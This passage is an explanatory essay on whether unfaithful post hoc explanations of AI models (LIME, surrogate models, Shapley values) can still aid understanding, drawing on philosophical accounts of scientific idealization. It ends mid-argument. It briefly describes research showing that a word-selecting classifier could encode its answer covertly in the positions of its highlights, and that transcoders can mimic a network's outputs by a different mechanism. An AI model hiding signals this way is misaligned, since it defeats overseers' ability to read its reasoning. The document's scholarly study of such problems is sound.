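# Can an explanation of an AI model be better for being unfaithful to it?

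## What does it mean for an explanation to lack fidelity to its model?

A black-box model is an AI model whose workings people cannot follow, either because it is too large and complex or because its owner keeps it secret. Most neural networks are black boxes. Their developers can see every number set during training, but they can't tell from those numbers why the network flagged one patient's scan and not another's.

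A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's output or behavior, produced after training and without changing the model. It might be a ranked list of the most influential inputs, a short rule, a highlighted patch of an image or a few sentences of text. People want these explanations to debug models, contest decisions and judge how far to trust a system. Sometimes the law requires them. A US lender that refuses someone credit must send a notice with the principal reasons, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes proposals to generate such notices with explanation methods when a black-box model made the decision.

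Many of these methods build a surrogate model, a simple model that an analyst fits to imitate the black box and that people then read as an explanation of it. A global surrogate imitates the black box over all its inputs, while a local surrogate imitates it only near one input. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, describe a trade-off between how complex the surrogate is, how closely it matches the black box and how wide a range of inputs it covers. A surrogate that covers a narrower range can more easily be both simple and close to the black box, which is the assumption behind the best-known method of this kind.

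### How LIME builds a surrogate

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Suppose a classifier has labeled a newsgroup post as being about atheism, and someone wants to know why. LIME proceeds like this:

1. It describes the post in terms a person can read, as a string of ones and zeros recording which words are present. The classifier itself may work on something much less readable.
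2. It perturbs the post, producing thousands of variants with random words missing.
3. It queries the classifier on each variant and records the probability of "atheism" that comes back.
4. It weights the variants by closeness, so that a lightly edited post counts for more than a gutted one.
5. It fits a sparse linear model to the recorded probabilities, meaning a weighted sum over a handful of words. Those words and their weights are the explanation.

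In symbols, let $f$ be the black box, $x$ the input, $g$ a candidate surrogate from some family $G$ of simple models, and $\pi_x$ the measure of closeness to $x$. LIME looks for

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G} \; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how unfaithful $g$ is to $f$ near $x$, and $\Omega$ measures how complex $g$ is. For the linear version,

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

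with $z$ a variant, $z'$ its description in ones and zeros, and $\pi_x(z)$ shrinking exponentially with the squared distance from $x$. For text, $\Omega$ is just a cap: it is zero for up to $K$ words and infinite beyond that. So LIME looks for the closest match among the word lists short enough to read. Infidelity enters the formula as a loss, something to push down as far as the cap on length allows.

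An approximate explanation can still be useful. One classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues examined got 94% of held-out posts right, but LIME showed something the accuracy figure couldn't, which was that the classifier relied on words from message headers, like "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Ribeiro and colleagues also acknowledge that the method has limits. A list of image patches can't express that a model calls sepia-toned photographs "retro", and if a model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation of it.

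### Matching the outputs

Fidelity is how well an explanation matches the model it explains. The standard definition for surrogates, given in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018), is how accurately the surrogate imitates the black box. One computes it with the same scores as ordinary accuracy, but compares the surrogate's answers with the black box's instead of the true ones.

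For example, a lender's model uses three facts about an applicant: yearly income and current debt, both in thousands of dollars, and years in the present job (tenure). The model and a surrogate for it are as follows.

- Model: approve if income ≥ 40 and (debt ≤ 10 or tenure ≥ 5).
- Surrogate: approve if income ≥ 40 and debt ≤ 10.

The surrogate leaves out job tenure. Suppose 8 out of 100 applicants have enough income but too much debt, and get their loans only because they have kept their jobs for five years or more. The surrogate predicts refusal for those 8 and agrees with the model on the other 92, so its fidelity is 92%.

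The 8 applicants the surrogate gets wrong all have high income and high debt. If there are 20 such applicants, the surrogate is right about 12 of them, or 60%, and about all of the other 80. The overall figure is the average of these two rates, weighted by group size: 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 100% = 92%. The surrogate predicts refusal for everyone in the group of 20, so it doesn't distinguish the applicants the model refuses from those it approves.

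Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, found the same pattern with fitted surrogates. Burger trained a small neural network on an artificial two-class problem, picked 50 points where the network gave the two classes almost equal probability, and fitted a surrogate around each. The average squared gap between the surrogate's probability and the network's was 0.054 over the whole neighborhood and 0.109 close to the point being explained. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than a constant guess, the surrogates scored 0.74 overall and 0.26 near the point. This is a hard test because the network's output changes quickly at such points, and the surrogates were ordinary logistic regressions without LIME's closeness weights, so these numbers shouldn't be taken as LIME's own error rate. Still, people are likely to want reasons for borderline cases, and a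 fidelity score means little unless the reader knows which inputs it was computed on.

### Matching the computation

Two programs can sort the same list into the same order, one by swapping neighbors and the other by splitting the list and merging the halves. Even perfect agreement in outputs therefore doesn't show that two programs use the same method. Many researchers are referring to the method when they speak of "faithfulness", a word the literature uses more or less interchangeably with fidelity. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define a faithful interpretation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. They point out that anyone who tests for this by comparing outputs assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The sorting programs are a counterexample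 to that assumption.

Researchers who study the insides of language models encounter this problem in practice. They use tools such as the transcoder, a more readable component trained to reproduce the output of part of a network, which they then inspect in place of that part. A note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a site for this kind of research, raises the concern that the replacement may get the right output by a different mechanism, and that the two mechanisms may give different outputs on unfamiliar inputs. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the failure in a toy logic problem where the researchers knew the true computation. The network worked in several dependent steps, but the transcoders replaced these with a sum of one-step shortcuts that matched the network's behavior without showing how one step depended on another.

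An intermediate kind of match concerns which parts of the input mattered. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examines the practice of studying an open language model as a stand-in for a closed one. It reports that the two models can agree in their predictions or in their internal mechanisms without giving weight to the same parts of the input.

Even that narrower question has no single test. Two popular tests use the inputs that an explanation names. The sufficiency test keeps only those inputs and checks that the output stays the same. The comprehensiveness test deletes them and checks that the output falls. These tests can disagree about why an applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 5 was approved, if a missing fact counts as failing its threshold. An explanation that names income alone passes for comprehensiveness, because the approval disappears when income is deleted. It fails for sufficiency,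 because the approval also disappears when only income is kept. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two tests and a third one, which checks how well importance scores predict changes in the output, can each reverse the others' ranking of the same explanations. They argue that faithfulness is a single requirement that nobody has fully specified, and that the setting has to justify the choices that complete the specification. A thesis from the same year, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), likewise calls faithfulness an open validation problem. Anyone who defends an explanation for being unfaithful therefore needs to say which test it fails.

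### Matching the world

A model predicts something about the world, such as who will repay a loan or who has a disease. Its predictions can be wrong, and an explanation that matches the model perfectly will reproduce its mistakes. If all eight of the long-tenure applicants went on to default, the surrogate would have predicted repayment more accurately than the model, but its fidelity would still be 92%.

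Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, measured the gap. For each dataset Eshbaugh trained a neural network on the data, a plain linear model on the same data, and a linear surrogate on the network's predictions. The score throughout is R², the share of the variation that a model accounts for, with 1 as the maximum. On a dataset of medical insurance costs the surrogate matched the network with a score of 0.92. Against the real costs the scores were:

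| Model | R² on real costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on the data | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate trained on the network | 0.67 |

So a surrogate with high fidelity predicted the costs worse than a linear model fitted without the network. The surrogate missed whatever made the network more accurate than a linear model.

The gap is surprisingly large, though. Two linear models, one fitted to the network's predictions and the other to the real costs for the same people, can differ only by whatever linear pattern remains in the network's errors, and a well-trained network should leave little of that. The 0.67 probably reflects something particular to this network or this split of the data, and it is one result on one benchmark. The general point doesn't depend on this result, because fidelity is defined without reference to the real world.

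Eshbaugh's housing experiment suggests the opposite. The training data covered only the middle 80% of the income range in a set of Californian house prices. The surrogate's typical error was 0.199 larger than the network's on that middle range, but 0.086 smaller on the richest tenth, which neither had trained on. Fidelity was about 0.65 in both ranges, so the surrogate was no closer to the network on the richest tenth. The network's predictions got worse there, and the linear surrogate's got worse by less.

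Which target matters depends on who is asking. Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, imagines a patient, Jack, whom an algorithm diagnoses with a rare disease that he shows no signs of. Jack might ask "Why this diagnosis?" to learn about the algorithm, if he suspects that it treats his race as a symptom, while his doctor might ask to learn about Jack's body, if the doctor thinks the algorithm has found an unknown marker of the disease.

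*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two versions of Shapley values, a technique from game theory for dividing the credit for a prediction among the inputs. The first version is true to the model and gives credit only to inputs the model uses, while the second also gives credit to inputs correlated with those. In a loan experiment, Chen and colleagues set each applicant's top-ranked inputs to the average one by one, and the predicted risk of default dropped much faster with the first version's rankings. Another experiment used gene measurements from leukemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 genes out of 1,000, and the second version's rankings identified more of the 40. When applied to a model of mortality, the second version gave credit to body mass index, which that model had never received as an input.

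An explanation that misdescribes the model can therefore be better for the biologist, who cares about the model only as a way to learn about genes. It helps by telling the biologist about the genes rather than the model. Someone who has just been refused a loan wants to know about the model itself, so for that person it is simply an error to credit inputs the model didn't use.

### Plausibility and completeness

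Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to people, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that confusing plausibility with faithfulness is dangerous, because a judge who sees a defendant's risk score with a persuasive but false explanation may be worse off than with the score alone. They also argue that people cannot assess faithfulness, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation.

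Usefulness also doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain its answers. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users make better decisions because they trust the sensible-looking highlights and discount the silly ones, yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. They help because they covertly signal whether the answer is right, and a green light for right answers would work just as well without being presented as an explanation of the model's reasons.

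An explanation can also be faithful by the usual definition and still mislead readers about how the model reached its decision. Some text classifiers first select a few words and then decide from those words alone, so the selection is faithful by construction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, pointed out that the part that selects the words could determine the answer and encode it in the selection, for instance by highlighting the start of the text for "positive" and the end for "negative". They trained a separate network to predict the classifier's decisions from the positions of the highlights alone. For one design, it was right on 69% of film reviews, where chance is 50%. That doesn't prove the classifiers used such a code, but the usual definition of faithfulness doesn't rule it out.

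*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) splits fidelity into soundness, "nothing but the truth", and completeness, "the whole truth". An explanation of a music recommender loses soundness if it describes a simpler procedure than the one the recommender runs, and loses completeness if it shows a user only some of the listeners whose tastes the recommender drew on. "Applicants with income of at least 40 and debt of at most 10 get approved" is true of the lender's model but leaves part of it out. Adding "only" at the front makes the statement false of eight people. A LIME explanation usually loses some completeness because it names few words, and some soundness because it treats a nonlinear function as linear.

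### Accident and intention

Some infidelity is unintentional. LIME and similar methods learn about a black box by feeding it made-up inputs, which can be very unrealistic. When Burger added random noise to records from a census dataset, about 73% of the resulting records described physically impossible people, for example with negative capital gains or more hours of work than a week contains. A surrogate fitted to these records partly describes how the model treats people who can't exist. In another of Burger's experiments, changing the sampling method changed the surrogates' weights without a comparable change in their agreement with the model, so two people could get different explanations of the same decision with nearly equal fidelity scores.

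An explanation can also be unfaithful on purpose. Sullivan (2024) asks in *SIDEs* whether a lack of fidelity might have a positive role, and borrows the concept of idealization from the philosophy of science, where it means an intentional distortion in a theory or model.

An analyst might have knowingly left tenure out of the lender's surrogate because it decides so few cases. Or the fitting procedure might have missed the exception because it drew hardly any samples with high income, high debt and long tenure. Either way, the rule would score the same 92% and get the same eight applicants wrong, so no fidelity score can show which happened. But an analyst who chose to omit tenure knows where the rule fails and can warn the people it fails for. Appealing to an explanation's purpose can only justify distortions that someone made for a purpose, and much of what LIME gets wrong isn't deliberate.

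### Three claims

People who say that an explanation needn't be faithful may mean quite different things.

The mildest claim is that some infidelity is acceptable for the sake of simplicity. LIME's formula builds in this view. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that an explanation often cannot be fully faithful without completely describing the model, and Jacovi and Goldberg ask for graded standards that would let researchers call a method "sufficiently faithful" for practical use. On this view, the mismatch itself has no benefit. If two rules for the lender are equally simple, the one with 95% fidelity is better than the one with 92%, and a reader with unlimited patience should have the full rule. Even this mild claim is disputed. Sullivan reports that the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would give up black-box models altogether for high-stakes decisions, because explanations of them must be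 wrong.

A stronger claim is that infidelity is a means to a benefit. Dropping tenure from the explanation might help applicants see quickly that debt is the usual reason for rejection, or help a loan officer spot a bad decision sooner. Experiments can test whether it does, and the answer can vary with the reader and the task. If something else, such as a better diagram of the full rule, brought the same benefit without the mismatch, nothing would be lost by switching to it.

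The strongest claim is that infidelity is itself part of what makes the explanation good. The surrogate without tenure would then explain the lender's ordinary decisions better than the full rule, even to a reader who could take in the full rule without effort, because leaving tenure out shows that it makes no difference to those decisions. Defending this claim requires an argument about what explanations are for. Experiments in which people do better with the shorter rule can't establish it, since the results are equally consistent with the longer rule merely being hard to read.

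## How can a scientific model that is partly false help people understand?

The argument that a falsehood can make an explanation better comes from the philosophy of science. Physicists, biologists and economists routinely explain things with idealizations, which are deliberately false assumptions, and they often keep them even when more accurate ones are available. In *Idealization and Many Aims*, Potochnik distinguishes the false assumption from the model it helps to build. The model can be close to the truth even if the assumption is far from it. Participants in this debate agree that idealized models are useful, but disagree about whether the false assumption itself contributes to people's understanding.

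### The ideal gas law and its limits

The usual example is the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure $P$ of a gas to its volume $V$ and temperature $T$:

$$PV = nRT$$

Here $n$ is the amount of gas in moles (one mole is about $6 \times 10^{23}$ molecules) and $R$ is a constant. Physicists can derive the law by assuming that molecules are points without size and that they exert no forces on each other. No real gas is like that. The van der Waals equation corrects both assumptions, and for one mole it reads

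$$P = \frac{RT}{V-b} - \frac{a}{V^2}$$

The constant $b$ is the space the molecules themselves take up, which leaves them less room to move and raises the pressure. The constant $a$ measures the attraction between molecules, which lowers the pressure. For carbon dioxide, $a$ is about 3.64 L²·bar/mol² and $b$ about 0.0427 L/mol.

Take one mole of carbon dioxide at 350 K (77 °C), so that $RT$ is 29.1006 L·bar. In a 29-liter container the two equations give

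- Ideal: 29.1006 / 29 = 1.0035 bar
- Van der Waals: 29.1006 / 28.9573 − 3.64 / 29² = 1.0049 − 0.0043 = 1.0006 bar

The ideal figure is about 0.3% too high. If the same gas is squeezed into a quarter of a liter, they give

- Ideal: 29.1006 / 0.25 = 116.40 bar
- Van der Waals: 29.1006 / 0.2073 − 3.64 / 0.25² = 140.38 − 58.24 = 82.14 bar

Now the ideal figure is about 42% too high. (The van der Waals equation is itself idealized, so this compares a crude model with a better one, rather than with a pressure gauge.)

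The same false assumptions are harmless in the first container and ruinous in the second, and a physicist can tell in advance which it will be. For a thin gas, the van der Waals equation simplifies to

$$\frac{PV}{RT} \approx 1 + \frac{b - a/RT}{V} = 1 - \frac{0.082}{V}$$

with $V$ in liters. Anyone who can live with an error of 1% at this temperature therefore needs to give the mole of gas a bit more than 8 liters. This is what it means for an idealization to have known limits of use. The law is false everywhere, but its users know where the falsehood starts to matter and which equation to switch to when it does.

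The limits also depend on the question. *Idealisations in Economics*, a post on the group blog Crooked Timber, takes an example from the philosopher Michael Strevens. Ignoring the constant collisions between gas molecules hardly affects the calculated product of pressure and volume. But someone who wants to know how fast the gas will spread out of an open container needs to include the collisions, because they slow the spread a great deal. The number of collisions left out therefore doesn't show how serious the omission is.

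### Three practices

Scientists idealize for different reasons, and Michael Weisberg sorted these into three practices in *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007).

In Galilean idealization, scientists simplify a problem because they can't solve the real one yet. They expect to put the complications back as their methods and computers improve. Tolerating the falsehood until then fits the mildest of the three claims about infidelity, that some of it is acceptable.

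In minimalist idealization, scientists keep only the factors that make a difference to what they are explaining. They don't plan to add the rest back later, because they don't think doing so would improve the explanation.

Multiple-models idealization means building several models that contradict each other, because no single model serves every purpose. *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (Elgin, 2022) gives the example of the atomic nucleus, which physicists model as a drop of liquid for some problems and as a rigid shell for others.

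Elliott-Graves and Weisberg (2014), in *Idealization*, hold that each kind of idealization has its own justification. The same equation can be used for more than one kind. A student who uses the ideal gas law because the van der Waals equation is too hard is idealizing in the Galilean way. A physicist who could easily use either, but picks the ideal law to explain why a warm balloon swells, needs a different justification, and Strevens, Elgin and Potochnik each offer one.

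### Strevens: falsify only what makes no difference

Strevens's *Depth: An Account of Scientific Explanation* holds that explaining something means finding its difference-makers, the factors whose change would change the outcome. As Sullivan describes the procedure, one starts with a causal model that entails the outcome and removes parts for as long as the model still entails it. The removed parts made no difference to the outcome. This procedure removes collisions between molecules from the explanation of Boyle's law, the rule that a gas's pressure and volume vary inversely at a fixed temperature.

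A model can leave out collisions between molecules without being false. Scientists sometimes go further and assume that collisions don't happen, partly because this is simpler. Strevens adds that denying an obvious fact is a way to communicate that the fact is irrelevant, which readers might not have expected. Readers know that molecules collide, so when a textbook sets the collisions to zero, they can infer that collisions don't matter to the explanation.

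This defense covers the 29-liter container, where molecular forces shift the pressure by 0.3%, but not the quarter-liter one. Even in the large container, it depends on how precisely we state the pressure we want to explain. The forces don't affect whether the pressure is about 1 bar, but they do affect whether it is 1.0006 or 1.0035 bar. The signal also reaches only readers who know that the assumption is false. A reader who had never heard of collisions would come away believing that gas molecules pass through each other.

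Strevens's account firmly supports the claim that unfaithfulness can be a means to a benefit. It less clearly supports the strongest claim, that unfaithfulness is part of what makes an explanation good. On his view, leaving out what makes no difference improves an explanation for any reader. But a model can leave out collisions without denying that they happen, and a footnote saying "collisions don't matter here" would tell readers the same thing as the denial.

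### Elgin: some falsehoods show what is worth noticing

Strevens's rule explains why an idealization does no harm. Catherine Elgin thinks idealizations do more good than this suggests, and calls the useful ones "felicitous falsehoods". She says in *True Enough* (2004) that they give people access to features that the falsehoods share with the facts.

A partly false model can help people understand through exemplification, which is how a sample works. A paint chip has a color, a size and a weight, but it refers only to its color, and a customer who understands paint chips ignores the rest. A model likewise exemplifies only a few of its features. Diagrams of the Earth's orbit usually show a long, thin ellipse, although the real orbit is almost a circle. Elgin doesn't count such a diagram as a mistake, because it exemplifies being elliptical but not any particular shape of ellipse.

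People can reason under a model's rules and then apply the result to the real thing. For example, they can use $PV = nRT$ to work out how a change in temperature affects the pressure of a gas. They treat the real gas as an ideal gas with some distortions, and ignore the distortions. If the answer is accurate enough, Elgin argues, they also have reason to think that the forces between molecules play no significant part in this behavior.

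That last inference can fail when a model's errors cancel. By the van der Waals equation, one mole of carbon dioxide in one liter at 1,025 K has a pressure only 0.2% away from the figure the ideal gas law gives. But the size of the molecules raises the pressure by 4.5%, and their attraction lowers it by 4.3%. The ideal law ignores both effects and is accurate here because they nearly cancel, so it would be wrong to conclude that molecular size is irrelevant. As with the two sorting programs, matching the output doesn't show that the model has the workings right.

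Elgin has a better argument about patterns. When water drips from a tap, a physicist can model the thread of water just before it breaks as a one-dimensional line and leave out gravity, even though gravity is acting on it. The simplified model explains why different liquids, dripping in different circumstances, have the same shape at the breaking point. Nobody could do an exact calculation for each liquid and each tap. But Elgin says that even if someone did them all, "too much information is an impediment to understanding." That person wouldn't thereby see that gravity is irrelevant or that the liquids share a pattern, Elgin argues, since every calculation would differ in its details.

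If Elgin is right, the strongest claim holds, because a falsehood can help even readers who could understand the accurate version. But *Partial truth versus felicitous falsehoods* argues that Elgin's falsehoods are valuable only as a means to understanding, by leading people to partial truths that the models contain.

### Potochnik: distort even real causes to expose one pattern

Strevens permits falsehoods only about factors that make no difference, and Angela Potochnik drops this restriction. Any event has many causes and fits many causal patterns. By a causal pattern, Potochnik means a regularity in how changing one thing changes another, which is limited in scope and can have exceptions. When pressure builds up in a can of hairspray left in a car on a hot day, the can fits the pattern in the ideal gas law, and the car fits the pattern of the greenhouse effect, since sunlight enters through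 the windows more easily than heat radiation leaves. On Potochnik's view, someone understands the event when they grasp a causal pattern that is really present in it and that bears on what they wanted to know. A model may have to misdescribe causes that belong to other patterns in order to make that one visible.

Game-theory models of cooperation show how false a model can be and still help people understand. Vampire bats that have fed will sometimes regurgitate blood for a hungry roostmate, and biologists have long used this as a textbook case of reciprocity. In a simple model, two bats can each feed the other whenever they meet. A bat gains $g$ when it is fed and loses $c$ when it feeds the other, and after each meeting the two meet again with probability $w$. A reciprocator feeds its partner at the first meeting and then does whatever its partner did at the previous one.

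Two reciprocators each gain $g - c$ per meeting, over an average of $1/(1-w)$ meetings. A bat that never shares gains $g$ from a reciprocator once, and nothing after that. So in a population of reciprocators, sharing pays better than refusing if

$$\frac{g-c}{1-w} > g, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad wg > c$$

With $g = 3$, $c = 1$ and $w = 0.5$, a reciprocator collects 4 and a freeloader 3.

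Payoffs alone don't determine how a strategy spreads, so modelers usually assume an infinite population of bats that reproduce asexually, with each offspring copying its parent's strategy. The more successful strategy then spreads exactly in line with its payoff. Real colonies are small, and their bats reproduce sexually. In a colony of thirty, a few unlucky deaths could wipe out the sharers even though $wg$ is greater than $c$, and a sharer's pups might not share. Chance and inheritance both affect what happens in a colony, and the model misrepresents both.

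Potochnik accepts the assumption of an infinite population when the aim is to understand the role of natural selection, as long as chance hasn't outweighed selection in that case. If the aim is to understand the role of chance, the same assumption is useless. In *Abandoning Veritism*, Potochnik makes a similar argument for cooperation models that assume strategies spread according to their success. Including the true genetics would make an explanation more accurate about one species, but the explanation would no longer show a pattern that covers both bacteria and governments.

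The pattern does have to exist, though, and researchers dispute whether it does in the bats. The dissertation *Cooperation and Social Bonds in Common Vampire Bats* reports that many researchers doubt that reciprocity explains the food sharing at all. It attributes some of the difficulty in defining and testing reciprocity to translating strategies from game theory too literally. If bats share food for some other reason, the model may still explain well how reciprocity could work, but it won't explain why the bats share.

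On Potochnik's view, the strongest claim survives with a qualification, because the argument for it starts from the limits of human minds, which need simple patterns to understand a complicated world. It isn't clear what follows for a reader without those limits. Elgin criticizes Potochnik on this point and compares models to telescopes and calculus, which nobody regards as mere compensation for human limits.

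### The objection that only the true parts do the work

Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, accept that idealized models help scientists but deny that the falsehoods in them deserve credit for the understanding. (Sullivan later wrote *SIDEs*.) They argue that a falsehood makes calculation easier or makes something easier to notice, but that scientists could have learned the same things without it, with more effort. They also argue that an idealized model succeeds only to the extent that it agrees with the accurate one.

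They work this through on the gas law. Physicists can calculate the pressure of a gas from its partition function $Z$, a sum over all the states the gas could be in, with a weight for each that depends on its energy. If the $N$ molecules ignore each other, each one can be anywhere in the volume regardless of the rest, and so contributes one factor of $V$:

$$Z = V^N f(T)^N$$

where $f(T)$ depends only on temperature. The pressure is $kT$ times the rate at which $\ln Z$ changes with volume, where $k$ is another constant. Since $\ln Z$ contains the term $N \ln V$, that rate is $N/V$, and therefore $PV = NkT$. This is the ideal gas law again, with a count of molecules in place of moles. The false assumption has made the sum easy, and it has drawn attention to the irrelevance of molecular forces.

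Without the assumption, the same theory yields the virial equation:

$$\frac{PV}{NkT} = 1 + \frac{B}{V} + \frac{C}{V^2} + \frac{D}{V^3} + \dots$$

The term with $B$ covers forces between pairs of molecules, the one with $C$ covers triplets, and so on, to whatever precision is wanted. When the volume is large, every term after the 1 becomes tiny, so a physicist can learn that the forces hardly matter by calculating their effect. For example, the van der Waals figures above give a $B$ of about −0.082 liters for the mole of carbon dioxide, so $B/V$ is −0.003 in the large container and −0.33 in the small one.

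In the small container, the ideal gas law still sets the forces between molecules to zero, and a reader who took this to mean that the forces are irrelevant would be badly misled. That inference is right only where the accurate equation agrees with it. Sullivan and Khalifa conclude that the idealization helps people understand gases only insofar as it is approximately true, and that where it is false it offers convenience instead.

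Sullivan and Khalifa apply the same steps to Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation. Two kinds of counters occupy a grid, and each counter moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbors are of its own kind. The board ends up segregated. The model ignores moving costs, racist institutions and much else. They point to later work that surveyed real people's preferences and confirmed that such preferences contribute to segregation in American cities. If the surveys had found otherwise, nobody would have reason to think that the model included a real cause of segregation.

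They conclude only that the leading accounts haven't shown that falsehoods contribute to understanding, not that falsehoods never can. This leaves the burden of proof on those who defend the accounts. If this conclusion is right, an unfaithful explanation may still be acceptable, and its infidelity may save effort, but the stronger claim that infidelity itself contributes to understanding fails.

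### Replies

One reply is that the shortcut does contribute to understanding, because many people would never have noticed that molecular forces are irrelevant if they'd had to work through the virial equation. Sullivan and Khalifa answer with an absurd case in which people can grasp that Einstein's IQ is irrelevant to gases only by believing that gas molecules are sentient beings who have banished him. The belief would lead them to a truth, but it seems wrong to say it has any value as inquiry. Sullivan and Khalifa also distinguish a model's legibility, meaning how easily people can follow it, from its power to explain the world, since even a crackpot theory can be perfectly legible.

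The Einstein case is fair up to a point, but it isn't much like the gas law. The banishment story would work equally well for any conclusion, while the no-forces assumption can be checked, gets more accurate as the gas thins out, and comes with an estimate of its error. The assumption is therefore a much better shortcut, though still only a shortcut.

Elgin holds that the virial equation can itself mislead. The philosopher Paul Grice described a rule of conversation that speakers should say only what is relevant, so people assume that what they are told is relevant. An audience that sees terms for pairs and triplets of molecules will wonder why they are there, even if the speaker says to ignore them. Elgin thinks this applies to understanding as well as conversation, since people grasp how the relevant factors are related when the irrelevant ones are out of the way. This is a good argument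 for leaving things out but a weaker one for saying anything false, because a speaker could follow Grice's rule just as well by not mentioning molecular forces.

Potochnik probably has the best reply to that. Some models can't just leave out the details they get wrong. A model of how cooperation evolves needs an assumption about how traits pass from one generation to the next, because without one it can't connect payoffs to changes in the population. If the model is to be simple, that assumption has to be false. The false assumption is still informative, because describing the bats as copying a single parent's strategy indicates that their real system of inheritance doesn't stop them from fitting the pattern. Potochnik adds that scientists keep using idealized explanations after more realistic ones become available, which would be odd if they only wanted to get closer to the truth.

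A defender of truth can still restate the lesson without the falsehood, by saying that the bats behave roughly as an infinite, asexual population would. That statement may be strictly true, and it seems to contain whatever the model teaches about the bats. Potochnik agrees that idealized models can be true of patterns, but replies that scientists set out to explain the bats themselves, and the model is still false of them. The two sides now agree on nearly everything that matters to a working scientist, and they differ mainly over whether the explanation has to be true of the pattern or of the bats.

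A more radical reply denies that models have separate true and false parts. *Models Don't Decompose That Way* argues that the assumptions in an idealized model work together and distort most of what it describes, so its success can't be credited to its accurate parts. On this view, such a model is justified because it lets scientists apply mathematical techniques they couldn't otherwise use. The gas law is a poor example for this reply, since the virial equation writes the ideal part and each correction as separate terms. The reply is stronger where no such series exists and nobody can say how large each correction would be, but in those cases it is also harder to know where the model will fail.

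So the objection looks strong for gases, where an accurate theory explains why the false one works. It is less decisive for models like the one of the bats, where the accurate alternative would be a different model for every species.

### A cutoff at five kilometers

Idealizations can also fail in ways that all these philosophers could agree on. Sullivan contrasts the gas law with a model that RIVM, the Dutch national health institute, built in 2021 to measure the spread of nitrogen pollution. To keep the computation manageable, the model treated nitrogen from roads as traveling only 5 km, but nitrogen from farms as traveling much farther. It therefore attributed a disproportionate share of the pollution to farms, and the cutoff was later removed for that reason.

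As an example with made-up numbers, suppose a nature reserve receives 70 units of nitrogen from farms and 30 from highways that are all more than 5 km away. In the model, 70 units come from farms and none from roads. The total is 30% too low, a smaller error than the ideal gas law makes in the quarter-liter container. But farms account for all of the nitrogen in the model, and a government deciding who has to cut emissions would act on that figure.

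The cutoff was a Galilean idealization, made to save computing time. Strevens's rule forbids it for the question of who pollutes, because how far road nitrogen travels makes a difference to the answer. Potochnik tolerates distorted causes when they are incidental to the question, but this question was about those causes. By Sullivan and Khalifa's test, the cutoff led to a wrong answer, because a more accurate calculation would have divided the blame differently. The same cutoff might have been harmless in a model used only to estimate how much nitrogen one farm would save by halving its herd, since that estimate doesn't involve roads.

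## Is an unfaithful explanation of an AI model only a rationalization?

According to the rationalization objection, post hoc explanations give convenient reasons for a model's output instead of describing what produced it. A manager rationalizes in the everyday sense when he rejects a job applicant out of dislike and afterwards points to a gap in the applicant's résumé. If surrogates do the same for black-box models, they can't be defended on the grounds that the ideal gas law is also false, because physicists use that law to find out how gases behave, while the manager's story hides why he rejected the applicant.

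### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin gave the objection its best-known form in a 2019 article, *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*. Rudin's claim that such explanations "must be wrong", which Sullivan and *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) both quote, rests on a short argument:

1. Suppose an explanation matched a black-box model perfectly and people could follow it.
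2. It would then give every answer the black box gives, so the owner could use it and throw the black box away.
3. So people only need explanations for black boxes that no readable model matches perfectly.
4. Any explanation of such a black box therefore differs from it somewhere, and is wrong there.

For high-stakes cases, Rudin recommends interpretable models, meaning models simple enough to follow directly, such as a short decision tree. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), by Rudin and colleagues, adds that explanations lend authority to black boxes and can create misplaced trust in them.

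The argument works for explanations that could in principle replace the model, but many explanations couldn't. Take the lender from earlier, whose model approves applicants if income ≥ 40 and (debt ≤ 10 or tenure ≥ 5). It refuses Ana, who has an income of 60, a debt of 14 and four years in her job. "The model would have approved Ana if her debt had been 10" is exactly true, but the lender couldn't use that statement in place of the model. A post on a Cardiff University blog, *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2*, makes a similar point about cars. A driver can truthfully explain why the engine died by naming something they forgot to do, without describing how the engine works.

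So the claim that an explanation "must be wrong" applies to LIME but not to every true remark about a single decision. LIME's linear formula gives a prediction for every input near the one being explained, and some of those predictions will differ from the model's.

### Ersatz understanding and insincerity

Babic, Gerke, Evgeniou and Cohen (2021), writing about medical AI in *Science*, say that the reasons a surrogate offers are not necessarily the actual reasons for a prediction, or even causally related to it. They object that a doctor who reads these reasons may come away with a false impression of understanding the system, which they call "ersatz understanding". Knoks and Raleigh report in their 2022 survey, *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, that Babic and colleagues want regulators to demand reliable performance from medical AI rather than explanations.

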